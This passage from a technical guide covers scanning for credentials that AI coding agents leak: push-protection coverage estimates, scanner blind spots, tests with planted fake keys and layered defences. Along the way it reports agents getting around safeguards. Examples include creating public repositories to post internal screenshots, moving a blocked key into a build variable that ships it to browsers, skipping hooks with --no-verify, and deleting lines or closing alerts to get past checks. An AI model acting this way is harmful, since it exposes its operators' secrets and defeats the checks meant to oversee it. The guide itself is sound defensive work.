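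Whether to use the mix of live keys or of all leaked keys depends on what a team wants to prevent. If issuers cancel a leaked npm token within minutes, blocking the push mostly saves the team from replacing it, but a leaked database password may work for years. The mix of live keys is the better guide to lasting exposure, despite the passwords it omits.

### A rough estimate of overall prevention

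The effect of blocking and the make-up of exposed keys can be combined into an estimate of the share of all leaks that default push protection prevents:

share prevented = r × b

Here r is the share of attempted leaks that involve keys of recognised types, and b is the share of those that the block stops. Truffle Security's result suggests that b is about one half. Estimating r is harder because the study covers only the mix of keys that reached public code, after the block had already stopped some.

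If the 51.8% described the mix before any blocking, r would be the remaining 48.2%, and the block would prevent half of that, or 24% of all leaks.

If the 48.2% figure described the mix after blocking, r would be larger. Out of every 100 keys that got through, 48.2 would be of recognised types, and the block would have stopped another 48.2 keys of those types. It would therefore have stopped 48.2 of 148.2 attempts, or 33%.

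In fact the live keys come from both periods. Truffle Security dates 63.2% of them to before default blocking and 36.8% to afterwards. Assume that recognised types were always the same share of attempts, and that the chance of a key surviving doesn't depend on its type or age. Then r has to satisfy

0.632r + 0.368 × 0.5r / (1 − 0.5r) = 0.482

The first term covers keys from before default blocking, and the second covers keys from afterwards, when blocking stopped half of the recognised ones. The solution is about 0.545.

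| What the 51.8% is taken to describe | r | Share of all leaks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The mix before blocking | 48.2% | 24% |
| Both periods, in the proportions Truffle Security found | 54.5% | 27% |
| The mix after blocking | 65.0% | 33% |

These percentages are only illustrative. The survival figures above show that a secret's chance of survival depends heavily on its type, and the recent surge in Gemini keys has changed the mix of attempts. Replacing one half with the reported 53% only moves the range to 26–35%. The uncertainty in r is larger. If the scanner recognised none of the 58% of secrets that GitGuardian classes as generic, r would be at most 42% on the first reading, and the block would prevent at most 21% of leaks.

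GitHub reports that push protection blocks about 30% of newly detected secrets, which falls inside the range. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two figures have different denominators. GitHub's includes only the secrets it detects, either at the push or later, and covers more types than push protection blocks by default. If GitHub detected two thirds of all leaked secrets, for example, the 30% would be only 20% of the total.

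The formula is more useful than the range to a team deciding what to rely on, because it shows that even a block nobody could bypass would prevent no more than r, which is between 48% and 65% in these examples. To prevent more, a scanner has to recognise more types. GitHub's AI model for passwords could raise r for the paying organisations that turn it on, but it won't change the default for public repositories, which is what Truffle Security measured. Private repositories don't get that default, so if the shop keeps its code private and sets up no scanner, nothing will block its leaks.

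A team can estimate r for its own project by listing the credentials its agents can read. Suppose these are a GitHub token, a Google Cloud service account key, a MongoDB connection string and a Google API key. Push protection blocks the first two by default, so if an agent is equally likely to leak any of the four, r is 50%. Turning on GitHub's optional rule for MongoDB connection strings would raise r to 75%. Switching from one well-known scanner to another would probably bring a much smaller gain on the types both already recognise.

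### Applying the figures to coding agents

None of these figures covers agent-written code alone. The secrets in SecretBench date from November 2022 or earlier, before coding agents were in common use. The Stack v3 runs to August 2025 and must contain some agent-written code, but Truffle Security doesn't separate it from code written by people. GitHub's counts of pushes also combine the two. Jha and colleagues point to a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions.

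A detection rule works the same way whoever wrote the line, so recall for a particular format should carry over from developers to agents if the surrounding text is similar. The formula's two numbers, r and b, are less certain to carry over. An agent may leak a different mix of credentials, depending on which files it reads and which commands it runs, which would change r. It may also respond differently when a push fails. A developer can bypass the block with a few clicks, but a team can withhold that permission from an agent, which should bring b closer to 100%.

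The most direct way to estimate the share is to log each secret the scanner blocks when an agent pushes code, along with its type. Every month or so, the team scans the full history with a second scanner, preferably one that is good at finding the types the first misses, and has someone review the findings. If after six months the first scanner has blocked 18 different secrets and the second has found 22 more that got through, the first caught 18 of 40 known leaks, or 45%. The true share is probably lower, because some secrets will have escaped both scanners. To estimate how many, the team can plant fake credentials of each type in a test repository and count how many the two scanners find.

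## Secret types and locations that scanners miss, and how to test for them

Planted fake credentials reveal a scanner's gaps only if they resemble the secrets it tends to miss. Some misses come from faults inside a rule, such as a boundary that fails after a hyphen, or from credential pairs split between two files. Most other misses have a few causes, each needing a different fix.

### New issuers with no rule yet

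GitGuardian found 113,000 new DeepSeek API keys in public commits in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became widely known that January, but GitHub's default rules didn't include its keys for about the first seven months of the year. GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025), published on 7 October, lists a DeepSeek detector among the patterns added over the previous two months.

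Even then, a new detector may only raise alerts. The same announcement lists two token types from the security company Aikido that GitHub detects but doesn't block. The live check for DeepSeek keys arrived later, in March 2026.

Other AI services are likely to have the same problem. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Leaks of keys for Brave Search, which agents use to search the web, rose 1,255%. GitGuardian added 105 detectors that year, but it has seen keys from more than 1,270 providers.

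A team knows when its project starts using a new service long before the scanner's maker does, so it can write its own rule before giving an agent the key. Agents sometimes add a service mid-task without anyone noticing, so it also helps to have the automated build compare the names in the project's sample settings file with a list of names the team's rules cover. If an agent adds `NEWAI_API_KEY` and no rule covers it, the build fails and someone writes a rule.

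### Older versions of a key

A scanner may recognise an issuer's new keys but miss its old ones. GitHub warns that push protection may not support older versions of some tokens because they cause more false positives. For Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud file storage, push protection supports only recently created keys. If the shop still uses a storage key created years ago, an agent could push it and GitHub would not block the push.

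The best remedy is to issue a new key in the current format and cancel the old one. Until then, a custom rule can find the old key by the text around it. For example, a rule for Azure connection strings can look for `AccountKey=` followed by 86 Base64 characters and two equals signs.

### Passwords and connection strings

The 2023 comparison showed that recall for passwords and database addresses varies widely between scanners. These secrets also make up a large share of leaked secrets that have no recognisable format. When GitGuardian sorted such generic secrets by purpose, 29% were for databases and other data storage, the largest group it could identify. It could not assign a purpose to about 42%.

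A connection string has a structure that a rule can match, such as `postgresql://user:password@host`. A password on its own may have no recognizable structure, but the shop chooses its own database passwords, so it can add one. It could replace `winterboots24` with `shopdb_` followed by 32 random letters and digits, then write a rule for that prefix. GitHub did the same with its tokens. Knowing the prefix doesn't help an attacker, because the random part is too long to guess.

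### Encoded values and values split across lines

Suppose the shop runs its software on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, and asks an agent to write the configuration. Kubernetes configuration files usually hold secrets in Base64, so the agent encodes the Stripe key before writing it to `secret.yaml`. Anyone can decode the key, but a scanner rule that searches for `sk_live_` no longer matches it.

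GitHub now detects some Base64-encoded secrets and blocks pushes that contain them, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more* (2025). In November 2025, the list of supported types included keys from Databricks, Groq, Hugging Face and GitLab, but not Stripe. GitHub planned to add more types.

A team can write a rule for the encoded prefix. Base64 turns every three characters into four, so the encoded prefix depends on how many characters come before the key. If that number is zero or a multiple of three, the encoded text contains `c2tfbGl2ZV`. With one extra character it contains `NrX2xpdmVf`, and with two it contains `za19saXZlX`. A rule that matches any of these three strings covers every position. Gitleaks' `--max-decode-depth` option decodes text before applying the rules, so the team doesn't need a separate rule for each issuer's encoded prefix.

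Line breaks cause a similar problem. Mishra's scanner checks each added line of a push separately, so it can't match a key that continues on the next line. An agent may split a key just to keep its lines short:

```python
SENDGRID_KEY = ("SG.first-part-of-the-key"
                "rest-of-the-key")
```

Python joins the two pieces of the key when the program runs. A scanner that reads the whole file can miss this key too, because quotation marks and spaces interrupt it. One remedy is a low-severity rule that flags a known prefix followed by a string too short to be a whole key. Private keys normally fill many lines, but they are easier to detect because a rule can match the standard opening line alone.

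### Files and places the scanner skips

GitHub doesn't apply push protection to a push of more than 50 MB to a public repository. On other large pushes, the check can time out, in which case GitHub lets the push through and raises an alert afterwards. Push protection also doesn't block a push containing more than 1,000 secrets that already have alerts. An agent that commits a database dump or a folder of downloaded packages could exceed these limits. A scanner that runs on the agent's machine before the push isn't subject to GitHub's limits.

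Other scanners read a file but can't handle its contents. Most websites serve minified JavaScript, which a build tool has compressed by removing spaces and shortening names. *Secrets That Survive Everything* found that the built-in secret rules of JSluice, an open-source scanner, reported nothing on such files. Nuclei, another scanner, reported nothing when it read JavaScript files from disk, because its rules are written for web server responses. A user could have mistaken these empty reports for evidence that the files were clean.

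Build products can also contain files that git ignores. A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs to run. If an agent writes a build script that copies the whole project folder into the image, the image will include `.env`. GitGuardian examined Docker images that their owners had unintentionally exposed to the internet and found secrets in 18% of them. Of the 23,000 secrets in those images, 15% still worked. A team can avoid this by excluding `.env` from the image and scanning each image before publishing it.

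Secrets also leak outside code. In GitGuardian's data on its business customers, 28% of incidents in 2025 appeared only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and another 4% appeared both there and in code. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. If agents post progress reports or error messages to these tools, the team should scan those posts too.

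### Screenshots

*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, where coding agents had been posting screenshots. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were in more than 900 repositories.

In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to show that a visual change worked. GitHub's image upload for pull requests works only in a web browser, and the agents were using the command line, so they put the screenshots in a public repository instead. When Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, the agent reasoned that reviewers couldn't see images from a private repository in the pull request's description, so it created a public one.

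The method could spread quickly. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved it as a reusable skill within a week, and they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews.

No text scanner could have read any of the 13,000 images, whether it used regular expressions, an entropy filter or a language model trained on code, because a key in a screenshot is stored as pixels, not text. A text scanner could have checked only the text that accompanied the images, such as file names and the written summaries that agents at the software vendor posted.

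Glow doesn't say how many of the images showed credentials. Its examples are mainly customer billing records, financial consoles and unreleased features, so the 13,000 figure is not a count of leaked secrets.

A scanner that could read images might still have missed these because of where they were stored. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, outside the company's GitHub organisation. Some were attached to releases, which do not appear in a repository's file list. Glow advises companies to check the public repositories, releases and gists (short files shared through GitHub) of everyone who has committed to their private repositories, including former employees.

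To prevent such leaks, a team can give agents a private place to upload images and have them take screenshots only in a test account with invented data. It can also convert images to text with optical character recognition and scan the result. This is less reliable than scanning the original text, because confusing a zero with the letter O can stop a rule from matching or make a working key fail a live check. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Glow's further advice that the security team, rather than each developer, should control how agents are configured.

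### Keys that the build adds

Blocking a commit can lead an agent to leak the same key in another way. Suppose the shop's scanner blocks a commit that contains the Stripe key, so the agent moves the key to a build setting called `REACT_APP_STRIPE_SECRET_KEY`. The key is no longer in the repository, but build tools for React, a library for web pages, can copy settings whose names begin with `REACT_APP_` into the JavaScript that the website sends to every visitor.

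*Secrets That Survive Everything* examined credentials exposed in this and similar ways. An authorised security review of about 2,000 web applications and other web assets at one organisation found that 113 (5.65%) served at least one live credential to visitors. Claude Opus 4.7 then searched their JavaScript files for secrets, without access to the output of any scanner under test, and GPT-5.5 agreed with 207 of its 247 candidates. After human review, which added 27 secrets that Claude had missed, the final list contained the 194 credentials used in the nine-scanner comparison described earlier.

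Four of the scanners, including TruffleHog, let users add rules, and the study gave them the same six. The rules covered:

- Azure application identifiers
- Azure application secrets
- 32-digit hexadecimal keys for Azure's API gateway
- JWTs
- keys for Microsoft's monitoring service Application Insights
- settings encrypted with the JavaScript library CryptoJS

The study compared the four tools' results with and without these rules on a subset of 129 credentials. The rules raised recall by a factor of between 3.9 and 7.1. TruffleHog gained the most, going from 9 credentials (7.0%) to 64 (49.6%). SecretSifter, which received no extra rules, found 75.2%.

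Hemanth Gorijala, who wrote the study, also develops SecretSifter. The September paper says that SecretSifter's rules were fixed before the list of credentials existed. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026), a follow-up from November, adds that several of those rules were written with knowledge of the credential types this organisation used. Gorijala also chose the six extra rules to match the most common types on the list. Both SecretSifter and the six rules would probably do worse on another company's code.

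Using a language model to build the list of secrets kept SecretSifter's output out of it, but like SecretBench, the list omits any secret missed when it was built. The organisation also relies heavily on Azure, so the results are weak evidence for organisations that mainly use Stripe and MongoDB.

The reported numbers have problems. Two of the six rules target the gateway keys and the encrypted settings, yet the four tools with those rules found none of the 91 credentials of these types. A rule for 32 hexadecimal digits should match a gateway key, so something may have gone wrong in running the rules or counting the matches. If TruffleHog had found all 91, its total would have been 162 of the 194, more than SecretSifter's 151. The breakdown by type also credits SecretSifter with 189 credentials instead of 151. The paper attributes the difference to credentials with more than one type, but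 the sizes of the types add up to exactly 194, so double counting can't explain it.

The follow-up uses a slightly different list of 198 values but reports the same counts for the other eight scanners, including 71 for TruffleHog. It says these counts come from default settings, whereas the September paper says the four adjustable tools had the extra rules. At least one description is probably wrong, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Gorijala also reports that with the six rules, the best of the other scanners were statistically indistinguishable from SecretSifter on unencrypted values.

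This suggests that a few rules for an organisation's own credentials can matter more than the choice of scanner, though I would not rely on the factor of seven. The six rules need tightening before they are used to block anything. Two of them match any string in a common UUID format and any 32 hexadecimal digits, which are both common in minified code. SecretFinder, one of the four tools, produced 1,402 false alarms along with its 63 correct findings. Requiring a name such as `Ocp-Apim-Subscription-Key` near a gateway key would remove many of these false alarms.

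Scanning the finished files, usually in a folder called `dist/`, before deploying them can catch keys added by the build. This still misses settings that the website fetches while it is running, so the team should occasionally scan the live site too. A program on the server should hold the shop's Stripe key and make the requests to Stripe, so that the key is never in browser code.

### Planting keys to test a set-up

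A team can test for all these gaps by planting harmless keys and recording which layer catches each one.

1. Create a private test repository with the same scanner settings as the real ones.

2. List the credentials the agents can reach, and generate fakes from the issuers' formats, as when testing a single rule. Give each fake a correct checksum if its format has one. Avoid published sample keys and words such as `EXAMPLE`, which scanners may ignore.

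3. Give the agent the fakes in `.env`, ask it to do some ordinary tasks, and see where it writes them. Place the rest by hand, imitating files from the agents' past work. Keep the usual neighbouring settings, because Mishra found that TruffleHog's recall depends strongly on them.

4. Push one fake at a time. A single recognised secret blocks the whole push, and GitHub shows at most five, so a group of fakes can hide a miss.

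5. Test each layer separately. If the commit scanner blocks a fake, the push check never receives it, so turn off the earlier layers before testing the later ones.

6. Record whether each layer blocked the fake, only raised an alert, or did nothing.

A layer that lets inactive keys through will ignore randomly generated fakes, but a real key from an empty test account with no useful permissions can test it. GitGuardian also offers honeytokens, which are decoy credentials, including Amazon keys, that alert their owner when someone uses them. The scanner's own live check may set off that alert. GitHub has a sample token type that can confirm scanning is on, but it doesn't show whether the scanner recognises the team's keys.

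The results below are invented for the shop, which has a commit scanner and GitHub's push protection at its default settings.

| Fake secret and its location | Commit scanner | Push protection | Cause of the miss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe key in `config/payments.json` | Blocked | Blocked | None | None |
| GitHub token in `tests/data.json` | Missed | Blocked | Allowlist exempts the folder | Narrow the exemption |
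| Key from a new AI service in `search.py` | Missed | Missed | No rule yet | Write a rule |
| Old Azure Storage key in `deploy.yml` | Blocked | Missed | Legacy format | Issue a new key |
| Database password in `settings.yml` | Missed | Missed | No fixed format | Add a prefix and a rule |
| MongoDB connection string in `compose.yml` | Blocked | Missed | Rule off by default | Turn it on |
| Stripe key in Base64 in `secret.yaml` | Missed | Missed | Encoding | Decode, or match the encoded prefix |
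| SendGrid key split over two lines in `mail.py` | Missed | Missed | Line break | Add a rule for partial keys |
| Stripe key in `dist/main.js` | Not in the commit | Not in the push | Build adds it | Move it to the server; scan `dist/` |
| Stripe key in a screenshot | Missed | Missed | No text to scan | Use test data; add character recognition |

The commit scanner blocked three of the ten fake secrets, and push protection blocked two, including one the scanner missed. The other six got past both layers. The shop should start with the database password and the three Stripe keys, because those would do the most damage if leaked.

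After making the changes, the shop should repeat the test with new values, and again after every scanner update, because coverage changes often. In March 2026, GitHub added 37 detectors for 22 providers and listed 39 token types as blocked by default, according to *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March*. A monthly run would also reveal changes in issuers' key formats.

Ten cases are too few to estimate the true miss rate precisely. If they were a random sample of the secrets the shop's agents might leak, six misses out of ten would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%.

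Scanners that catch every fake secret in a small test may still miss many real ones. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n fakes is (1 − m)ⁿ. With ten fakes, this chance falls below 5% only if m is above about 26%, so scanners that catch all ten could still be missing a quarter of all leaks. Scanners that catch all of twenty fakes could still be missing about 14%. By the same 5% standard, ruling out a miss rate of 5% or more takes 59 catches without a miss, and ruling out 1% or more takes 299.

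The shop also chose its cases by hand, so even these limits don't strictly apply, because they assume a random sample. Mishra's all-or-nothing results suggest that planting a hundred similar Stripe keys would add little. The individual results are more useful than the total because each miss is a gap the shop can fix. A catch shows only that the scanner worked for that type of key in that place.

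## Scanning commits, pushes and pull requests

Tests with planted keys show which scans work, but not how often a team will need them. That depends on how often agents commit secrets, and the main evidence is GitGuardian's March 2026 report on public GitHub commits.

### How often agent commits contain secrets

Claude Code normally adds a `Co-Authored-By` line with an Anthropic email address to the message of each commit it helps write. GitGuardian used this line to identify the agent's commits, which grew from 22 in January 2025 to 2.16 million in December. It reports that 3.2% of these commits leaked a secret over the year, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

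Both percentages appear to be secrets per 100 commits rather than the share of commits that contain a secret, so a commit with five keys would count five times. Dividing the year's 28.65 million new secrets by its 1.94 billion commits gives 1.48%. Claude Code commits were 0.4% of the total and accounted for 0.9% of the leaks, which gives about 3.3%.

The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate.

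The yearly rate of 3.2% can't be an average of the monthly rates. December had more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits, so even if every other month had a leak rate as high as August's, the average would be about 2.6%. GitGuardian must have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently, but it doesn't explain how. Based on the monthly figures, Claude Code commits leaked secrets at most about twice as often as human commits over the year, and probably less.

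Much of the gap may come from commit size. From April onward, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as a human one, so twice as many secrets per commit would mean about the same number per line. GitGuardian says in one passage that the sizes evened out by the end of the year, but in another that Claude Code's commits remained consistently larger. If they did remain larger, the December figures would mean that Claude Code's commits had fewer secrets per line than human ones.

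Claude Code's users in 2025 weren't a random sample of developers either. Somebody new to programming who connects a hobby project to four AI services might leak a key with or without an agent. Comparing the same developers' commits with and without Claude Code would help separate the effect of the tool from the effect of who uses it, but GitGuardian doesn't offer such a comparison. It links the autumn drop in the leak rate to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. However, the rate seems to have started falling before then, and the user base was growing so fast that the December users may have been quite different from the August ones.

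Some agent commits are also counted as human, because a developer can remove the co-author line. If these commits leak secrets more often than human ones, they raise the measured human rate and make the gap look smaller. GitGuardian puts commits that an agent makes under its own GitHub identity in a separate "bot" category. The Claude Code figures cover only co-authored commits, so they probably leave out many unsupervised runs.

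GitGuardian argues that leaks ultimately reflect human decisions, because a developer can ignore a warning or tell the agent to include a key. That is fair when the developer reads each change before committing it, but Claude Code can also run `git commit` itself. The co-author line is the same whoever makes the commit, so these data can't show how many of the leaks a person approved.

The December figure of 13 secrets per 1,000 commits is the most useful one available for planning, although the models have changed a great deal since then and nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for 2026. At that rate, a team whose agents make 400 commits a month would commit about five secrets a month. There is no reason to expect fewer in private code, since GitGuardian found hardcoded secrets in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones, although internal repositories may also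 be older and larger.

### Where each scan runs

There are five places to scan code between the agent and the main branch. The table uses GitHub's features as examples for the last four.

| Layer | What starts it | Text it checks | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-commit hook | Git, at each local commit | Lines the commit adds | The commit |
| Scan through GitHub's MCP server | The agent | Code the agent sends | Nothing by itself |
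| Push protection | GitHub, at each push | The commits in the push | The push |
| Pull request scan | GitHub, on an open pull request | The pull request's commits or changed lines | The merge, if a rule requires it |
| Alert after the push | GitHub, after a push or an automated build | Repository history, discussions, build logs | Nothing; it tells someone to revoke the key |

### The pre-commit hook

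A pre-commit hook runs on the developer's or agent's machine just before git records a commit, and an error from the script stops the commit. With Gitleaks, two lines are enough:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
gitleaks git --pre-commit --staged --redact
```

The `--staged` option limits the scan to the changes the agent is about to commit. The `--redact` option keeps the secret out of the scanner's output, which matters because the agent reads that output.

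A secret in code is easiest to fix when a pre-commit hook catches it, because it isn't in the repository's history yet and the agent can replace it with a variable name and commit again. The hook can also use the team's own rules, such as one for a shop's `shopdb_` passwords, without a licence from the code host.

The hook's main weakness is that it is just a file on the machine where the agent works. Git keeps hooks in `.git/hooks`, which cloning doesn't copy. A cloud agent that starts each task with a fresh clone therefore has no hook unless its set-up script installs one, and the commit doesn't show whether the scan ran. An agent can also skip the hook with `git commit --no-verify`.

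An agent can create files and commits directly on GitHub through GitHub's own tools. These commits never pass through local git, so the hook on the agent's machine doesn't run for them.

### Scans that the agent has to ask for

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers a set of tools, with descriptions that the agent's software passes to the model. When the model calls a tool, the software sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

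GitHub's MCP server has a tool called `run_secret_scanning`. A developer can ask the agent to scan its current changes before it commits, or make this a standing instruction for the project. The agent then sends the code to GitHub's scanning engine, which returns the type and location of each secret. GitHub also lists steps for fixing each finding. The tool entered public preview in March 2026 and is now generally available. It works in public repositories, and in private ones with a GitHub Secret Protection licence.

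Like the hook, the scan runs early, and the team doesn't have to maintain its own scanner. But the agent has to remember to run it, send every changed file, run it again after the last edit and act on the result. The scan will miss a key in any file the agent leaves out.

It is also easy to set up wrongly. GitHub's documentation lists several conditions:

- The tool works only through the remote server that GitHub runs, not through a copy of the server on the team's own machine.
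- The default set of tools doesn't include it. A team has to turn on the `secret_protection` toolset and also name `run_secret_scanning` separately, because GitHub currently keeps that tool in a different toolset.
- A scan that returns no results may mean that the toolset is off. An agent could easily take that for a clean result.
- GitHub doesn't save the findings as alerts. They appear only in the agent's current session, so a security team can't check later whether the agent scanned or what it found.

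GitHub's pages are inconsistent about which settings the scan follows. According to the documentation, it uses the organisation's push protection settings and ignores the repository's, but the announcement of general availability mentions both levels. A team that relies on a repository's own settings should test the scan with a fake key first.

Connecting an agent to MCP servers adds a configuration file that should also be scanned for secrets. Many set-up guides tell users to put keys directly into this file. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked. The pre-commit hook should scan these files, and its allowlist should not exempt configuration folders.

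The secret checks in GitHub's `/security-review` command, which also runs on request, entered public preview on 17 November, according to Antipov. They cover more than 500 known formats and use GitHub's own model to detect passwords. They are still off by default, use paid credits, and check only the current changes, not the repository's history. Companies that build their own agents with Copilot's developer kit can also make the check a fixed step before the agent finishes a task. This is an improvement because the program then starts the scan whether or not the model calls it.

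Copilot's coding agent works on tasks in the background and opens a pull request when it is done. Since October 2025, it has also scanned its own new code for secrets. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* says the agent tries to fix any problems before finishing the pull request and lists what it did in the summary. Teams need no extra licence or configuration.

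The automatic scan removes the risk that the agent forgets to scan, but the agent still fixes what the scan finds. If it had already pushed the key to its branch, deleting the line in a later commit would leave the key in the history, even though the pull request could look clean. Somebody should read the summary and revoke the key if it mentions a secret. The scan also covers only Copilot's agent, so a team that also uses Claude Code or Codex needs the other layers for them.

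### Push protection

Push protection runs on the code host's server, so it doesn't depend on how the agent's machine is set up. It also covers commits, files and pull requests that an agent creates through GitHub's MCP server, which the local hook misses.

GitHub's push protection is on by default for public repositories, while private ones need a Secret Protection licence. Truffle Security's comparison suggests that it roughly halves leaks of the formats it recognises, so the list of formats matters a good deal. In April, GitHub added nine more formats to the default list, including three Cloudflare tokens and a PostHog key (*Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements*, 2026). Paying customers can turn on further formats and, since 2022, have also been able to block custom formats (*Secret scanning now push protects custom patterns*, 2022). The shop could use a custom format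 to add the `shopdb_` rule on the server as well as in the hook.

The table pairs the limits that GitHub documents, most of which concern large pushes, with ways to avoid them.

| Situation | What push protection does | What a team can do |
|---|---|---|
| The secret's type is outside the blocked subset | Lets it through | Turn the type on or add a custom pattern |
| The scan runs out of time on a large push | May let it through and raise an alert later | Have agents push after each small task |
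| A push to a public repository exceeds 50 MB | Skips the scan | Keep large files out of git; scan before pushing |
| A push contains over 1,000 secrets that already have alerts | Doesn't block | Keep data dumps and old test keys out of the push |
| A push contains more than five new secrets | Blocks, but shows only five | Scan locally for the full list |

The last limit can waste an agent's time, though it doesn't let any secrets through. If a push contains twelve new secrets and the agent fixes only the ones GitHub shows it each time, GitHub will refuse the push three times, whereas a local scan would have listed all twelve at once.

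GitHub checks that a legacy GitHub token is valid before reporting it, and it can do this only for tokens from the same system. If an agent copies a legacy token from a company's own GitHub Enterprise Server into a repository on GitHub's cloud service, secret scanning won't detect it. A custom rule in the hook could detect it if the rule also looked for a nearby name that suggests a token.

The AI model that detects passwords may close part of the larger gap, but it has a running cost. GitHub plans to charge the organisation that owns the repository and, in most cases, not to count the usage against a user's credits. An agent that pushes after every small edit could therefore run up charges that no individual's limit would stop. Small pushes are still better for avoiding time-outs, so the organisation should set a budget for the AI check before turning it on.

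### Whole files or only the changes

Scanners differ in how much of a changed file they check. A hook like the one above checks only the added lines. *Document limitation around scanning blobs outside of diffs*, an undated issue in GitLab's own tracker, describes a push check that scans the full contents of every file the push changes. The server component that sends the file to the scanner doesn't mark which lines changed.

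Suppose a developer at the shop committed a key on line 90 of `settings.yml` two years ago, and today an agent corrects a web address on line 5. A scan of only the changed lines lets the push through, but a scan of the whole file blocks it over a key the agent didn't write. The agent may then delete line 90 to get the push accepted, which could break the program that uses the key. The key would also remain in the commit history and still work.

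A scan of only the changes can miss a secret that is recognizable only from the text around it. If the identifier of an Amazon credential is already in the file and the agent adds the secret half, the added lines contain only half of the pair. A rule that requires the word `datadog` near a key has the same problem if that word is on an unchanged line. A scan of the whole file includes the missing text in both cases.

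For unattended agents, blocking only on secrets in the changes seems better, as long as something else checks whole files. A team can scan the entire repository and replace and remove the old keys before it gives an agent access. After that, even a whole-file scan should rarely stop an agent because of a key someone else committed.

GitLab may have changed its check since the issue was written, so a team that uses it should test its own version. The team can turn the protection off in a test project, push a file with a fake key, turn the protection back on, then change a different line in that file and push again. If GitLab blocks the second push, it is still scanning whole files.

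### The pull request

By the time a pull request exists, the agent's commits are on the server, so a scan at this point can keep a key out of the main branch but not off GitHub. The team can also use rules here that produce too many false positives for blocking pushes.

GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) describes a rule, introduced in September, that allows a merge only if GitHub has finished scanning the latest commit and no alert is open for a secret that the pull request's commits introduced. The rule is in public preview for customers with Secret Protection or the older Advanced Security licence. At first it covers only secrets from known providers, but administrators can add generic and custom patterns.

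The first condition makes up for push protection's time-outs, because an unfinished scan holds up the merge.

The second condition covers the commits as well as the final text. If an agent adds a key in one commit and deletes it in the next, a reviewer who reads only the final changes won't see the key, but the alert for the earlier commit still blocks the merge.

The rule protects only the branches that administrators have selected. An agent with permission to push straight to the main branch can avoid the rule by not opening a pull request, so the team should require pull requests on that branch too. Agents also shouldn't have permission to close alerts, because resolving an alert lifts the block even if nobody has revoked the secret.

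Copilot can now also look for secrets when it reviews a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), published on 17 November, confirms this part of Antipov's account. The review checks for over 500 known types of secret and uses language models to find those without a recognisable format, such as passwords. The feature is in public preview on Copilot's paid plans and has to be turned on in the repository's or organisation's settings.

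GitHub presents the resulting review comment as a chance to remove the credential before merging, not as a block, so an automated process that merges pull requests without reading the comments would merge the secret too. Antipov describes the review as covering only the lines a pull request adds, so it may also miss a key that an agent committed and then deleted. It is most useful alongside the merge rule, as a second check for passwords.

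A team without a Secret Protection licence can run Gitleaks or Betterleaks in its automated build and require that job to pass before a merge. The usual mistake is to scan too little history. GitHub's standard checkout step downloads only the latest commit, so the scanner misses any key that was committed earlier and has since been deleted. Setting `fetch-depth: 0` downloads the full history. Someone other than the agent should also have to approve changes to the build file, since an agent that can edit that file can remove the scan.

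### Alerts after the push

The last layer looks for secrets that have already reached the repository. It can shorten the time a leaked key keeps working if someone reads the alert and revokes the key, but it can't prevent the leak.

In November, GitHub (2026) extended this scanning to the logs of GitHub Actions, its automated build service. If an agent writes a test command that prints a whole request, like the one in the shop's payment fix, running it in GitHub Actions leaves the key in the log. GitHub scans each log when the run ends and, for supported key types, checks whether the key still works. The alert remains even if someone deletes the log.

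The preview is available only to enterprise customers, and an enterprise owner has to turn it on. It covers only runs that finish after that, so a key printed the week before stays undetected. It detects only providers' known formats, not a password such as `winterboots24`. GitHub sends no notifications for these alerts during the preview, so a team that turns the feature on should have a named person check the repository's alert list every week.

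### A minimum set-up

A team whose agents push code without supervision needs at least four of these layers. The set-up below assumes a private GitHub repository with a Secret Protection licence.

| Layer | How to set it up | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commit hook | Install it in the script that prepares the agent's environment; include the team's own rules; redact the output | Catches the key before it enters the history, while the agent can still fix it easily |
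| Push protection | Turn on every type the agents' credentials belong to; add custom patterns | Covers missing or skipped hooks and commits made directly on GitHub |
| Merge rule | Require pull requests on the main branch; include generic patterns | Catches secrets after a push check times out, and allows noisier rules without stopping every push |
| Alerts | Send them to a named person who can revoke each key | Limits the damage from secrets that reached the server |

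The hook and push protection are the most important pair of checks because they fail for different reasons. The hook can use any rule the team writes, but it may not run. Push protection doesn't depend on the agent to run it, but it recognises fewer types of secret by default and may skip very large pushes.

Running the same scanner in the commit hook and the build helps much less than running two different ones. If Gitleaks has no rule for a new AI service's keys, it will miss them both times. The second scan can still catch secrets if the hook didn't run, so it is worth having when there is no push protection. A team that can choose should use a different scanner for each layer and add its own rules to both.

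The MCP scan isn't part of the minimum because it doesn't run unless the agent calls it. It is a reasonable addition where agents work in environments that can't run a local scanner. Copilot's automatic scan and its code review are also worth using where the team already pays for them, but neither replaces blocking secrets on the server.

Without the licence, the shop could combine the hook with a required scan in the build. A key the hook misses would then reach GitHub before the build detects it, and the shop should revoke that key even if the pull request never merges.

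## Scanning shell commands and the settings files that store them

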